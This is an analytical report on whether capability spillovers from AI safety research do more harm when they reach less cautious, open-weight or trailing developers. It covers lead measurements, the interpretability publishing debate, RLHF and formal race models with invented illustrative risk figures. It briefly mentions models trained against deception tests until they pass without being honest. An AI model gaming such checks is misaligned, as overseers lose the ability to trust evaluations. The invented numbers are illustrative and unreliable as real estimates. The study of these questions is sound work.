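# Weighting AI research spillovers by the caution of the developers who receive them

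## What it means to weight a spillover by its recipient

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, but some of it also helps developers build more capable systems. Researchers who publish cannot choose which developers will use their results. The question is whether this help does more damage when it reaches certain developers, such as a less careful company, a company that lets anybody download its models, or a foreign competitor. The answer affects what safety researchers should publish and what they should hold back.

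Suppose a safety team works out why language models lose track of long tasks and publishes the explanation. The paper saves a month of work for each of two companies, one with the most capable models and the other some months behind. The simplest way to judge the paper is to add up the two months, but it seems odd to count them equally if the leading company tests its systems at length and holds back the ones that fail, while the other releases any system that runs. How differently the months should count depends on facts about the companies and the race between them, some of which are disputed.

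### Terms

A *spillover* is capability that developers gain from research with another purpose, here mostly safety research. *Uplift* is how much a piece of research advances one developer's capability, so a spillover produces one uplift for each recipient. The *weight* of an uplift is the harm or benefit that an assessor assigns to one unit of it, given who receives it. The example assumes that the uplifts are equal and leaves only the weights open.

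The *leader* is the developer, or small group of developers, with the most capable systems at a given time. A *follower* is any other developer that could catch up. The *lead* is the distance between the leader and the nearest follower, measured in months or in points on a capability scale. *Caution* is how much speed or performance a developer gives up to reduce the risk of serious harm, regardless of what it writes about safety.

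An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, explains why this difference matters for safety. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that releases weights permanently gives up these options because copies run on private machines. People who hold the weights can also often undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

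Caution, nationality and release policy are separate properties that are easy to confuse. Most leading Chinese companies release the weights of their best models. But in the model list that Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, published in May 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 are open-weight models, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is available only through an interface. These facts don't show how much speed the companies give up for safety.

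### Four effects of uplift

Uplift can change who reaches very powerful AI first. It can also change how careful everyone is on the way there, because it changes the lead. It can make very powerful AI arrive sooner, and it can change who holds power and who is able to do safety research. This division into order, caution, timing and power is this report's own, and it is useful mainly because the same uplift can help in some of these ways and do harm in others.

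Order is the easiest to put into numbers, and the numbers that follow are invented. Let the leader's system fail disastrously with probability 5% and the follower's with probability 20%. Let the follower arrive first with probability 10%, and assume that only the first system to arrive matters. The total risk is then

0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 20% = 6.5%.

If uplift to the follower raises its chance of arriving first to 12%, the total risk rises to 6.8%. If uplift to the leader lowers the follower's chance to 8%, the total risk falls to 6.2%. In general, if L is the leader's chance of disaster, F the follower's, and q the chance that the follower arrives first, the risk is L + q(F − L). The effect of changing q therefore depends on F − L. If the two developers are equally careful, F − L is zero and the risk is the same whoever wins. If the follower is more careful, helping it lowers the risk.

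| Chance that the follower arrives first | Risk if leader 5%, follower 20% | Risk if both 5% | Risk if leader 20%, follower 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 18.8% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 5.0% | 18.5% |
| 12% | 6.8% | 5.0% | 18.2% |

A single paper would hardly move anyone's chances by two percentage points, so the sizes mean little and only the sign carries over. The opening example also doesn't show that if a paper helps both companies equally, the leader's gain lowers q about as much as the follower's gain raises it, so the order of arrival barely changes. Through this effect, unequal weights change the verdict on a paper only when the uplifts are also unequal, for instance because the leader had already found the result and kept it private.

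A spillover can add more risk by reducing the leader's caution than by changing who is likely to arrive first. Suppose the leader sees the follower gaining and cuts its testing short, so that its own chance of disaster rises from 5% to 6% while the follower's chance of arriving first rises to 12%. The total risk is now 0.88 × 6% + 0.12 × 20%, or about 7.7%. Only 0.3 points of the 1.2-point rise come from the change in order. The rest comes from the leader's reduced testing, which has a large effect because the leader is still the most likely to arrive first. One race model, a mathematical game in which developers choose between safety and the chance of finishing first, formally derives this link between a smaller lead and less safety. In practice, the link holds only if the leader was using its lead for safety rather than, for example, product launches.

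Timing supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose the leader is 36 months from a very powerful system and the follower is 40 (invented numbers again). A paper that saves only the leader a month moves the arrival to month 35 and widens the lead to five months. If it saves only the follower a month, the system still arrives in month 36 and the lead falls to three months. Anyone who thinks the world needs more time to prepare should therefore count the leader's month as more harmful on timing alone. The best counterargument is that the leader could use the extra month for testing, so that the system would still arrive in month 36 but be safer. Whether leaders do this is an empirical question, and the counterargument depends mostly on the same assumption about how they use a lead as the argument in the previous paragraph.

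Power is the hardest of the four to quantify. Uplift to followers spreads capability among more actors. This is helpful if the main danger is concentration of power, meaning that one firm, state or small group controls the strongest AI and can escape ordinary checks, but harmful if the main danger is misuse by many people at once. Followers that release weights also let outside researchers study their models. AISI notes that certain kinds of safety research require access to a model's weights, including some of the work of its own Model Transparency team.

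The case for weighting a follower's uplift as more harmful than a leader's rests on three premises: that leaders are more careful than followers, that they use their lead for safety, and that uplift to followers shrinks that lead. These premises are fairly independent. The second is perhaps the easiest to forget, since a developer can be more careful than its rivals today and still not use an extra two months of lead for safety.

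Some critics object that protecting a leader's position concentrates power, and that the calculation leaves out the benefits that weaker or more open developers give outside safety researchers. Others doubt that the leaders are especially cautious, which directly challenges the first premise. The first two objections could hold even if all three premises were true, because they concern effects that the premises do not cover.

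### How large the leads are

Analysts usually measure a lead by taking the followers' best model and finding when the leaders first had one about as good. The results for 2026 range from about four months to about nine, depending on the test, the models and the rule for deciding that one model has caught up with another.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail the best models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number (GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 index points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11). This rule is generous to the open model, which counts as level once it comes out ahead in 5% of the statistical resamples.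 When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. Epoch gives two reasons to think the true gap is larger still: open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a prominent Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, twice Epoch's figure. Epoch's four months is the gap for the best open-weight models under a lenient test, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was not the strongest open-weight model that month. The two bodies roughly agree on DeepSeek V4 Pro itself. In Epoch AI's figures of July 2026 it scores 149.7, slightly below GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months before it.

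AISI has the best public measurement of hacking skills, which put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. Its internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI warns against using these tests to draw conclusions about other capabilities, or about whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

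They had not repeated it by the end of July, as far as anyone could tell. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3, the newest model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, significantly below the latest closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave a lag of six to seven months for open-weight models on Epoch's separate index of cyber skills, with GLM-5.3 as the best of them. AISI's July figure and Epoch's October figure come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't reliably show that the gap is widening.

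A lag of this size can still allow a lot of harm. In the same month, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox, which Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the strongest closed models to find weaknesses before similar models circulate without safeguards. This means a lead can improve safety even if the leader does not use it to be more careful.

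The lag also depends on the task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* covers a trial that the Israeli firm A Security released on 23 November 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, and both matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The trial included nothing from Anthropic, and a vendor ran it inside its own four-agent system, so it does not show that the lag has gone. The results still show that "months behind" is an average, and that on some tasks the followers may not be behind the closed models people actually use.

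Much of the public argument is about countries, and the figures are similar because most of the strong open-weight models are Chinese. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". This argument weights recipients by nationality, which amounts to weighting them by caution only if the American companies are more careful. In the latest press estimate, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts the renting of chips and American laboratories make distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) harder.

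If the lead is between four and nine months, a paper that saved a follower a month would cut it by between a ninth and a quarter. Few papers save anyone that much time, but the lead is short enough that a series of useful papers could plausibly shorten it significantly.

### Who counts as the leader

All of these figures compare followers with a frontier that includes several companies, and the lead within that group changes often. Epoch AI found in July 2026 that GPT-4 had topped its index for 352 days from March 2023, and that none of the 17 models to lead since then had stayed on top for even 100 days. The median stay was about seven weeks. Epoch counts any increase in the central estimate as a change at the top, so some of these changes fall within the margin of error.

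In the summer of 2026, for example, nobody could say with confidence which company led. ProPakistani reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on Epoch's index, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch recalculates the index as new results come in, and its July figures put GPT-5.5 Pro back in front, 161.3 to 161.0, with confidence intervals that overlap almost entirely.

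The seven weeks exaggerate the turnover among companies, because some OpenAI models took first place from other OpenAI models: o1 replaced o1-mini, and GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. According to ProPakistani, Anthropic had gone more than a year without the top position before June. But a research result takes time to reach a finished model, and the company that leads when a paper appears may well have lost the lead by then. It makes more sense to treat the handful of companies at the frontier as a joint leader and compare them with the developers some months behind. Any difference in weight between two frontier companies would have to come from a difference in caution, since neither is dependably ahead of the other.

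## The 2023 dispute over publishing interpretability research

A neural network computes its outputs from billions of numbers that it acquires in training, and nobody knows in advance what any of them does. Interpretability researchers try to find out how the network gets from its input to its output. In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this research, they look for individual parts that do recognisable jobs. The best-known discovery is the *induction head*, described by researchers at Anthropic in 2022, a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once in a document and the model has just read "Ada", an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". The Anthropic team argued that heads like this explain most of a language model's ability to pick up patterns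 from its input without further training.

Safety researchers want to understand how a model works internally so that they can, for example, check it for deception without relying only on its answers. But an engineer who knows which parts of a network make it perform well, and which kinds of network lack those parts, can also build a better network.

### The arguments for and against publishing

In April 2023 two safety researchers who had consulted many colleagues set out the arguments for and against publishing interpretability research. Their main arguments for publishing were that making AI safe is probably hard and will take many researchers, who can't build on work they can't read. They also argued that publishing draws in academics, gives newcomers a record that employers and funders can judge, and exposes findings to criticism.

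The case against publishing was that interpretability research could strengthen models in several ways, and that publication can't be undone. A study might reveal an improvement directly, though the two knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. It might also give somebody else an idea for an improvement, and its tools might help engineers find faults faster and so run more experiments. The two also worried that developers would train models against published tests for deception until the models passed without being honest.

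They proposed deciding case by case, by comparing how much a finding helps safety with how much it could help capabilities. Findings that could help capabilities a lot would go first to a few trusted people, and findings with little such potential would go to everyone. They thought basic insights into how networks function were the riskiest, while one more example of a known mechanism carried very little risk.

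This rule is hard to apply, partly because, as they said themselves, an interpretability tool that is better for safety probably also helps capabilities more. One researcher replied that people would often learn only years after publication whether a finding favoured safety or capabilities. The two also expected a few findings to have most of the effect, so a good record with minor papers is weak evidence about the next major one.

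Many of the objections came from people who wanted more publishing. Far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so secrecy harms the smaller field proportionally more. In a later discussion, one defender of publishing illustrated this with rough numbers. Suppose capabilities researchers outnumber equally good safety researchers by ten to one. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would rise by about 10%. If an end to publishing slowed safety research by half, that 50% loss would be much larger than the most that safety researchers could add to capabilities. The calculation is persuasive for ordinary papers, but it fails if some safety results are unusually useful for capabilities.

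Other commenters pointed out that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, also builds frontier models. One thought that its interpretability team must feel pressure to produce results that colleagues could use. Another replied that the team probably chose its own directions. For weighting recipients, the team's motives matter less than its place inside Anthropic, whose engineers can use a finding before anyone outside has read it. Publication therefore helps Anthropic little and mostly helps everyone else. Because developers benefit unequally, weighting them by caution can change the verdict on whether a paper should be published.

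### What the H3 architecture borrowed

The main example in the dispute was H3, a language-model design. Most language models use *attention*, which compares each token (a word or part of one) with all the earlier tokens, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models instead carry forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. They need less computation on long texts, but in 2022 they were worse at predicting language.

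*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used two small tests to find out why. In the induction-head test, a special marker appears somewhere in a sequence and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed the marker the first time. In the associative-recall test, the model reads several pairs, such as letters with numbers, and must give the number paired with a particular letter. The paper credited Anthropic's work on induction heads for the idea that these abilities matter. Two existing state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly, especially on the induction-head test.

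Fu and colleagues designed H3, a layer that can check whether the current token matches an earlier one and, if so, output the stored answer. One component keeps a log of recent tokens, and another can hold a token in memory for the rest of the text. The layer makes the comparison by multiplying their outputs with other signals from the input. The last column of the table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, for larger models trained on web text.

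| Design | Induction-head test (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.6 |

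Fu and colleagues took a diagnosis and a test for H3 from interpretability, but they based the layer's structure on linear attention, a 2020 approximation of attention that needs less computation. The bottom two rows also make the contribution from interpretability look less important. On its own, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3.0 points, but the difference was only 0.2 once each design had two ordinary attention layers. Those two layers could apparently supply most of what H3 had learned to do.

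### Whether H3 reached the leading models

H3 was soon out of date. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) simplified its design and again used the induction-head test, which had inspired H3's mechanism, as both a motivation and a benchmark. Mamba passed the test on sequences of more than a million tokens. Its main change was to make its layers adjust what they remember or forget according to the current token, whereas H3's state-space components apply the same operations at every position. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these designs, describes H3 as the last and most successful attempt to do without that adjustment.

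Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a weak link to Mamba. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of K3's 93 layers use a technique called Kimi Delta Attention. Raschka, who writes about model design, calls it a refinement of an earlier technique, Gated DeltaNet. The paper that introduced Gated DeltaNet, which *FlashQLA* (2026) cites, is subtitled "Improving Mamba2 with delta rule", and Mamba2 is Mamba's successor. But Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) trace K3's technique from linear attention through DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, a history that includes neither H3 nor Mamba. Linear attention is also older than the discovery of induction heads.

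Interpretability's contribution to K3 was therefore probably small, and K3's designers might well have reached the same design without it. Still, it is interesting that the visible recipient is a follower. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that several "frontier models" now mix linear attention with other kinds, and its examples include work from Moonshot and NVIDIA, which both release model weights. These examples don't show that followers gained more than leaders, because closed developers publish little about their architectures and outsiders can't tell whether they use the same ideas. Counting spillovers from published designs will therefore overstate the share that goes to developers that publish.

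H3 may also be an unrepresentative example. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that sustained study of attention's quirks has produced many fundamental improvements, often through informal analysis that people don't usually call interpretability. If such analysis counts as interpretability, the spillovers are larger than participants in the 2023 debate assumed.

### Sharing only within a trusted network

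Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wanted to limit who could use such results. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he endorsed a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with one another and commit to not using them to advance capabilities. He didn't think the field was close to dangerous insights, and he accepted that keeping research private would slow the field's growth. But he expected interpretability research to produce serious capability improvements before it could make a real difference to safety, and he thought researchers would need to stop publishing openly before those improvements arrived.

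One reply to Soares gave a reason to expect bigger spillovers in future. Developers have mostly improved models by trial and error, which gets more expensive as models grow, so interpretability might become a cheaper source of ideas.

Soares's network gives no weight to the uplift members receive, since they have promised not to use it, and full weight to everyone else's. Membership depends on that promise, not on a company's position in the race. The network would therefore exclude leading developers as well as followers, unless a leading developer could stop its safety team's knowledge from reaching the rest of its staff.

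I doubt that a large network could enforce the promise. Another reply to Soares suggested confidentiality agreements (legally binding or based on honour), a central list of trusted people and organisations, and a forum off the public internet. These measures would make it harder to pass on documents, but they would do much less to stop members from using remembered ideas at work, because the developer of a closed model never has to say where an improvement came from. We know that H3 drew on interpretability research only because Fu and colleagues acknowledged it. Researchers also change jobs and talk to friends at other companies, and a former OpenAI employee has described breakthroughs spreading informally. A few groups that know each other well could probably keep the promise, but each new member would make it harder to check.

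Secrecy also has drawbacks that grow as the research succeeds. Another commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* compared interpretability tools to software libraries, which become good because thousands of people use them and fix small things. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Someone else worried that if the cautious researchers stopped advancing capabilities, the fastest systems would come from teams who assume that capable models will be safe anyway.

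Leake (2024), who heads research at the safety group Orthogonal, wanted secrecy well beyond interpretability. *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* treats basically all ideas about AI as potentially harmful to spread. Leake has also argued that if nobody advertises how powerful AI is, the people who realise it will mostly be people who think hard about it, so the knowledge is more likely to be "in reasonabler hands". This seems too optimistic to me, because silence favours anyone who can work things out for themselves, including a reckless company with good engineers.

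### Training on human feedback

H3 is a weak example of a spillover because its influence is hard to find. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a clearer example. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Safety researchers developed the method to train models towards goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down.

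Paul Christiano, who had worked on the method at OpenAI, defended that work in January 2023. He argued that it had added little to the commercial value of models so far, because training a model to imitate good human answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed the method anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding the method back would have made people underestimate their models for longer and caused a more abrupt jump when they noticed.

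Critics replied that the method had turned OpenAI's strange text predictors into a product that ordinary people could use. The profits then paid for more capabilities research. The two sides disagree mostly about what would have happened without the method. Christiano is roughly right if imitation alone would have produced a successful ChatGPT a few months later, but nobody can test that now.

The order in which developers benefited is clearer. OpenAI gained first, with InstructGPT in early 2022 and ChatGPT that November. Anthropic published its own work with the method in April 2022. In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2, including a chat version trained with human feedback, and described the training in detail. So this spillover strengthened a leader first and reached followers later. Its largest effect may have been on timing, though, because ChatGPT's success brought money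 to both. Giving followers' uplift a higher weight would have missed most of that effect.

### Whether publication hands the lead to reckless developers

Human feedback made models more useful, so careless developers had a good reason to adopt it. An argument from 2026 concerns safety findings that only cost time. Cautious developers act on them and slow down, reckless developers ignore them, and publication can end up handing the lead to the reckless. The argument has four premises:

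1. Developers with stronger AI improve it faster than developers with weaker AI.
2. Cautious developers, who keep to higher safety standards, advance more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong work on policy, cautious developers will adopt more of the standards that safety research suggests than reckless ones will.

There is little evidence so far that having a lead helps a developer extend it, because the top spot on Epoch AI's index has changed hands too quickly. This could change if AI systems start doing most of the work of improving their successors, as the argument's proponent expects.

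The proponent thinks the second premise may be the weakest, but is still inclined to believe it. The premise holds for some findings but not others. Extra tests take time, and a failed test can mean expensive retraining, but some safety work makes a model more reliable and easier to sell. A commenter on Soares's post hoped for a "negative alignment tax" of this kind, where safer systems progress faster than unsafe ones.

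Premise 3 is plausible almost by definition if the two developers are otherwise alike. Premise 4 is plausible for findings that are burdensome to adopt, since nobody forces a reckless developer to use them, but doubtful for profitable ones. The argument is therefore strongest for a finding that takes a lot of time to adopt and improves nothing that customers notice.

Even then, the delay has to be quite large. In the earlier invented example, the total risk was 6.5%. Suppose a new test lowers the leader's chance of disaster from 5% to 4%, while the follower ignores it and stays at 20%. The total risk is then 4% + q × 16%, where q is the follower's new chance of arriving first. Publication does net harm only if q rises from 10% to more than about 15.6%. A test that delays the leader by a week would hardly do that, but a long series of expensive standards might, particularly when the lead is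 only a few months. The proponent recommends spending more on policy so that the standards bind everyone, which would address the problem more directly than withholding research.

### What withholding does to less careful developers

A 2025 argument, by contrast, favors sharing safety findings. Developers that keep them to themselves force other teams to repeat the work and leave competitors to build stronger systems without the techniques. The argument's proponent rejected the reply that it might be good if only the safest developer had the techniques, because developers without them don't stop working. The proponent concluded that it is safer if everyone can use the techniques, even if some choose not to.

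The same invented numbers show when this is right. Suppose the follower adopts a published finding and its chance of disaster falls from 20% to 15%, while the leader's stays at 5%. If the order of arrival doesn't change, the total risk falls from 6.5% to 6.0%. If the finding also makes the follower faster, the total risk is 5% + q × 10%, where q is the follower's new chance of arriving first, and publication still reduces the total risk as long as q is below 15%. So a finding can give a less careful follower some uplift and still reduce the risk, provided the follower uses it for safety. If the follower uses only the part that improves its products, it gets the uplift without the safety benefit.

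Leading developers withhold some research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and former staff described growing reluctance to help competitors or make the company's Gemini models look bad. Work may also go unpublished without being deliberately withheld, because researchers may prefer to spend their time on the next project rather than on writing a paper. Another reason not to publish, according to a commenter, is that much of the developers' safety research is about how people can supervise systems that outperform them, which is also quite useful for capabilities.

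A leading developer that keeps such a result private already has its own uplift from it, so the decision to publish depends mainly on how the followers' uplift compares with their added safety. The 2025 argument was for sharing through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading American developers. This could spread a sensitive technique without making it public, but it would exclude non-members, including any less careful followers whose systems most need the technique. Commenters doubted how much the Forum achieves in practice, and the proponent conceded that its full information-sharing agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check how members would enforce it.

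## A race model in which a smaller lead means less safety

A paper that helps followers can do harm even if no follower wins, because the leader may respond by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives this effect from a few assumptions about teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and it gives exact weights for uplift to each team.

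### The rules of the race

Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.8 scores 0.7. It would lose to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8 and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

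Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The other teams value the winner's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, a number between 0 and 1. Teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a team regards another's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

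The last quantity is µ, the highest capability a team can have. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point whatever µ is, so capability usually decides the race when µ is high, but when µ is low almost any team could win by dropping its precautions.

### How the lead sets the leader's safety

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. Call the leader's advantage in capability over the second team Δ, and the leader's safety s. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team values that success at 1 − e. To overtake, it must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, and winning at that level is worth almost s − Δ. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

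(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e and still win. If it went higher, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. Setting it lower would only raise the leader's own chance of disaster, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 when Δ/e is above 1.

The weights follow from this formula. The table gives the risk of disaster after various amounts of uplift, starting from a lead of 0.6.

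| Uplift | New gap between the teams | Risk if e = 1 | Risk if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.1 to the follower | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 to the leader | 0.7 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.1 to both | 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 to the follower | 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.6 to the follower | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.4 to the follower | 0.8, with the follower now ahead | 20% | 0% |

When enmity is 1, uplift to the follower reduces safety as much as the same uplift to the leader increases it, so a paper that helps both equally doesn't change the risk. When enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, so a little uplift to the follower is harmless if the lead stays at or above that level. Below it, each 0.1 drop in the lead adds 20 percentage points of risk, rather than the 10 it adds when enmity is 1, because the formula divides the lead by enmity.

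Very large uplift can lower the risk again. Risk is highest when the follower draws exactly level with the leader. If the follower gets well past the old leader, it has a lead of its own and room to be careful. Starting from a gap of 0.6, getting that far ahead requires uplift of more than 1.2, twice the original lead, which is far more than a single paper would normally provide.

### Which follower matters

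The formula depends only on the gap between the top two teams, so helping a third team has no effect until it passes the second. This makes the model hard to use as an argument against open-weight releases. Taken literally, it gives a lot of weight to a paper that helps one frontier company catch up with another, but none to a paper that helps an open-weight developer who is months behind.

This changes if some rivals are more hostile than others, a case Armstrong and colleagues mention but don't work out. The enmity in the derivation above is the follower's, since the follower decides whether to overtake. Suppose one rival is 0.1 behind the leader with an enmity of 0.1, and a second is 0.6 behind with an enmity of 1. The nearby rival would let the leader be completely safe (0.1/0.1 = 1), but the distant one would overtake if the leader's safety rose above 0.6 (0.6/1). The distant rival therefore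 sets the risk at 40%. For this reason, a foreign competitor's uplift could deserve extra weight even if that competitor were as careful as everyone else. This would require the competitor to prefer gambling to losing, which its nationality alone doesn't establish.

People can also change the level of enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust by, among other things, sharing technologies or discoveries, so the same paper could reduce both the lead and enmity. A paper that cuts the lead from 0.6 to 0.5 leaves the risk at 40% if it also lowers enmity from 1 to about 0.83. One publication seems unlikely to reduce enmity that much, though a long habit of sharing might.

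The Windfall Clause that Bova and colleagues study would reduce enmity more directly. Developers would promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI, which would make losing the race less bad for them. Suppose they pledged half, and regarded the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. By Bova and colleagues' formulas, an enmity of 1 would then have the same effect as an enmity of 0.625. A lead of 0.6 would allow a safety level of 0.96, cutting the risk from 40% to 4%. By comparison, withholding a paper worth 0.1 to the follower prevents only a 10-point rise in risk. However, a winner with that much power might ignore the pledge.

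### What the model takes for granted

Every team in the 2013 model has the same character. If the leader and the follower swapped capabilities, the new leader would be as careful as the old one, and the risk would stay the same. The model therefore supports protecting a lead, but it gives no reason to think that followers are reckless by nature or to prefer one company over another as the winner.

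The model also assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for safety. A team in the model gains nothing by arriving earlier than necessary, so it has no other use for spare capability. The model is therefore not evidence that real leaders use their lead for safety. In some later race models with different assumptions, a stronger follower reduces the risk.

A little experimental evidence suggests that position in a race affects caution. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also paid more. Unsafe moves raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often than players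 who were ahead.

This evidence is weak. Both hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed, and they found the effect of position only in later exploratory analysis. When both players had just moved safely, a player who was further ahead was less likely to make an unsafe move, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The opponent's previous move predicted unsafe moves more reliably. Winners also chose the unsafe move more often on average than losers, presumably because it was faster. If real races work like that, the leading developer may be ahead partly because it took more risks. The 2013 model rules this out by making capability a matter of chance.

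### When luck helps decide the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In a summary of that work, Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed out that top AI laboratories regularly publish results on capabilities and still invest significantly in safety research. Under the 2013 model, by contrast, the leader would take almost no precautions when rivals know that they are close, because Δ is then near zero.

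Their explanation is that research involves luck. In their version, a team whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where exp is the exponential function and m is *decisiveness*, which measures how strongly a small advantage affects who wins. At m = 0, both teams are equally likely to win. In the limit as m grows, the team with the higher score always wins and the leader's safety returns to Δ/e.

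Decisiveness changes the outcome most when two teams are tied. Solving Emery-Xu and colleagues' equations for a tie gives each team a safety level of 2/(m × e), capped at 1. The table uses an enmity of 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Risk of disaster when the teams are level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

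Suppose two level teams are both completely safe, and one cuts its safety to 0.9. At m = 2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55%, but its chance of winning without a disaster falls slightly, to 49.5%, so the cut isn't worth making. At m = 10, its chance of winning rises to 73% and its chance of winning without a disaster to about 66%. Its rival has the same incentive, so both teams keep cutting safety.

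Luck also reduces the weight on a follower's uplift. With m = 4, an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the equations give a total risk of about 35%. Uplift of 0.1 to the follower raises this by about 4.5 points, to about 39.5%, which is less than half the ten-point rise in the 2013 model. After the uplift, the follower wins about 35% of the time, and when it does, its chance of disaster is 62%, compared with 28% when the leader wins. In this model the follower is the more dangerous winner, even though the two teams have identical characters, because being behind leads it to take more risks.

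Luck may explain why leading laboratories invest in safety, but low enmity would have the same effect, and so would a fear of lawsuits or of losing customers. Their investment is also a fairly loose test of the 2013 model, because it shows that safety spending is above zero, while the model is about how much more safety work a developer would do with a longer lead.

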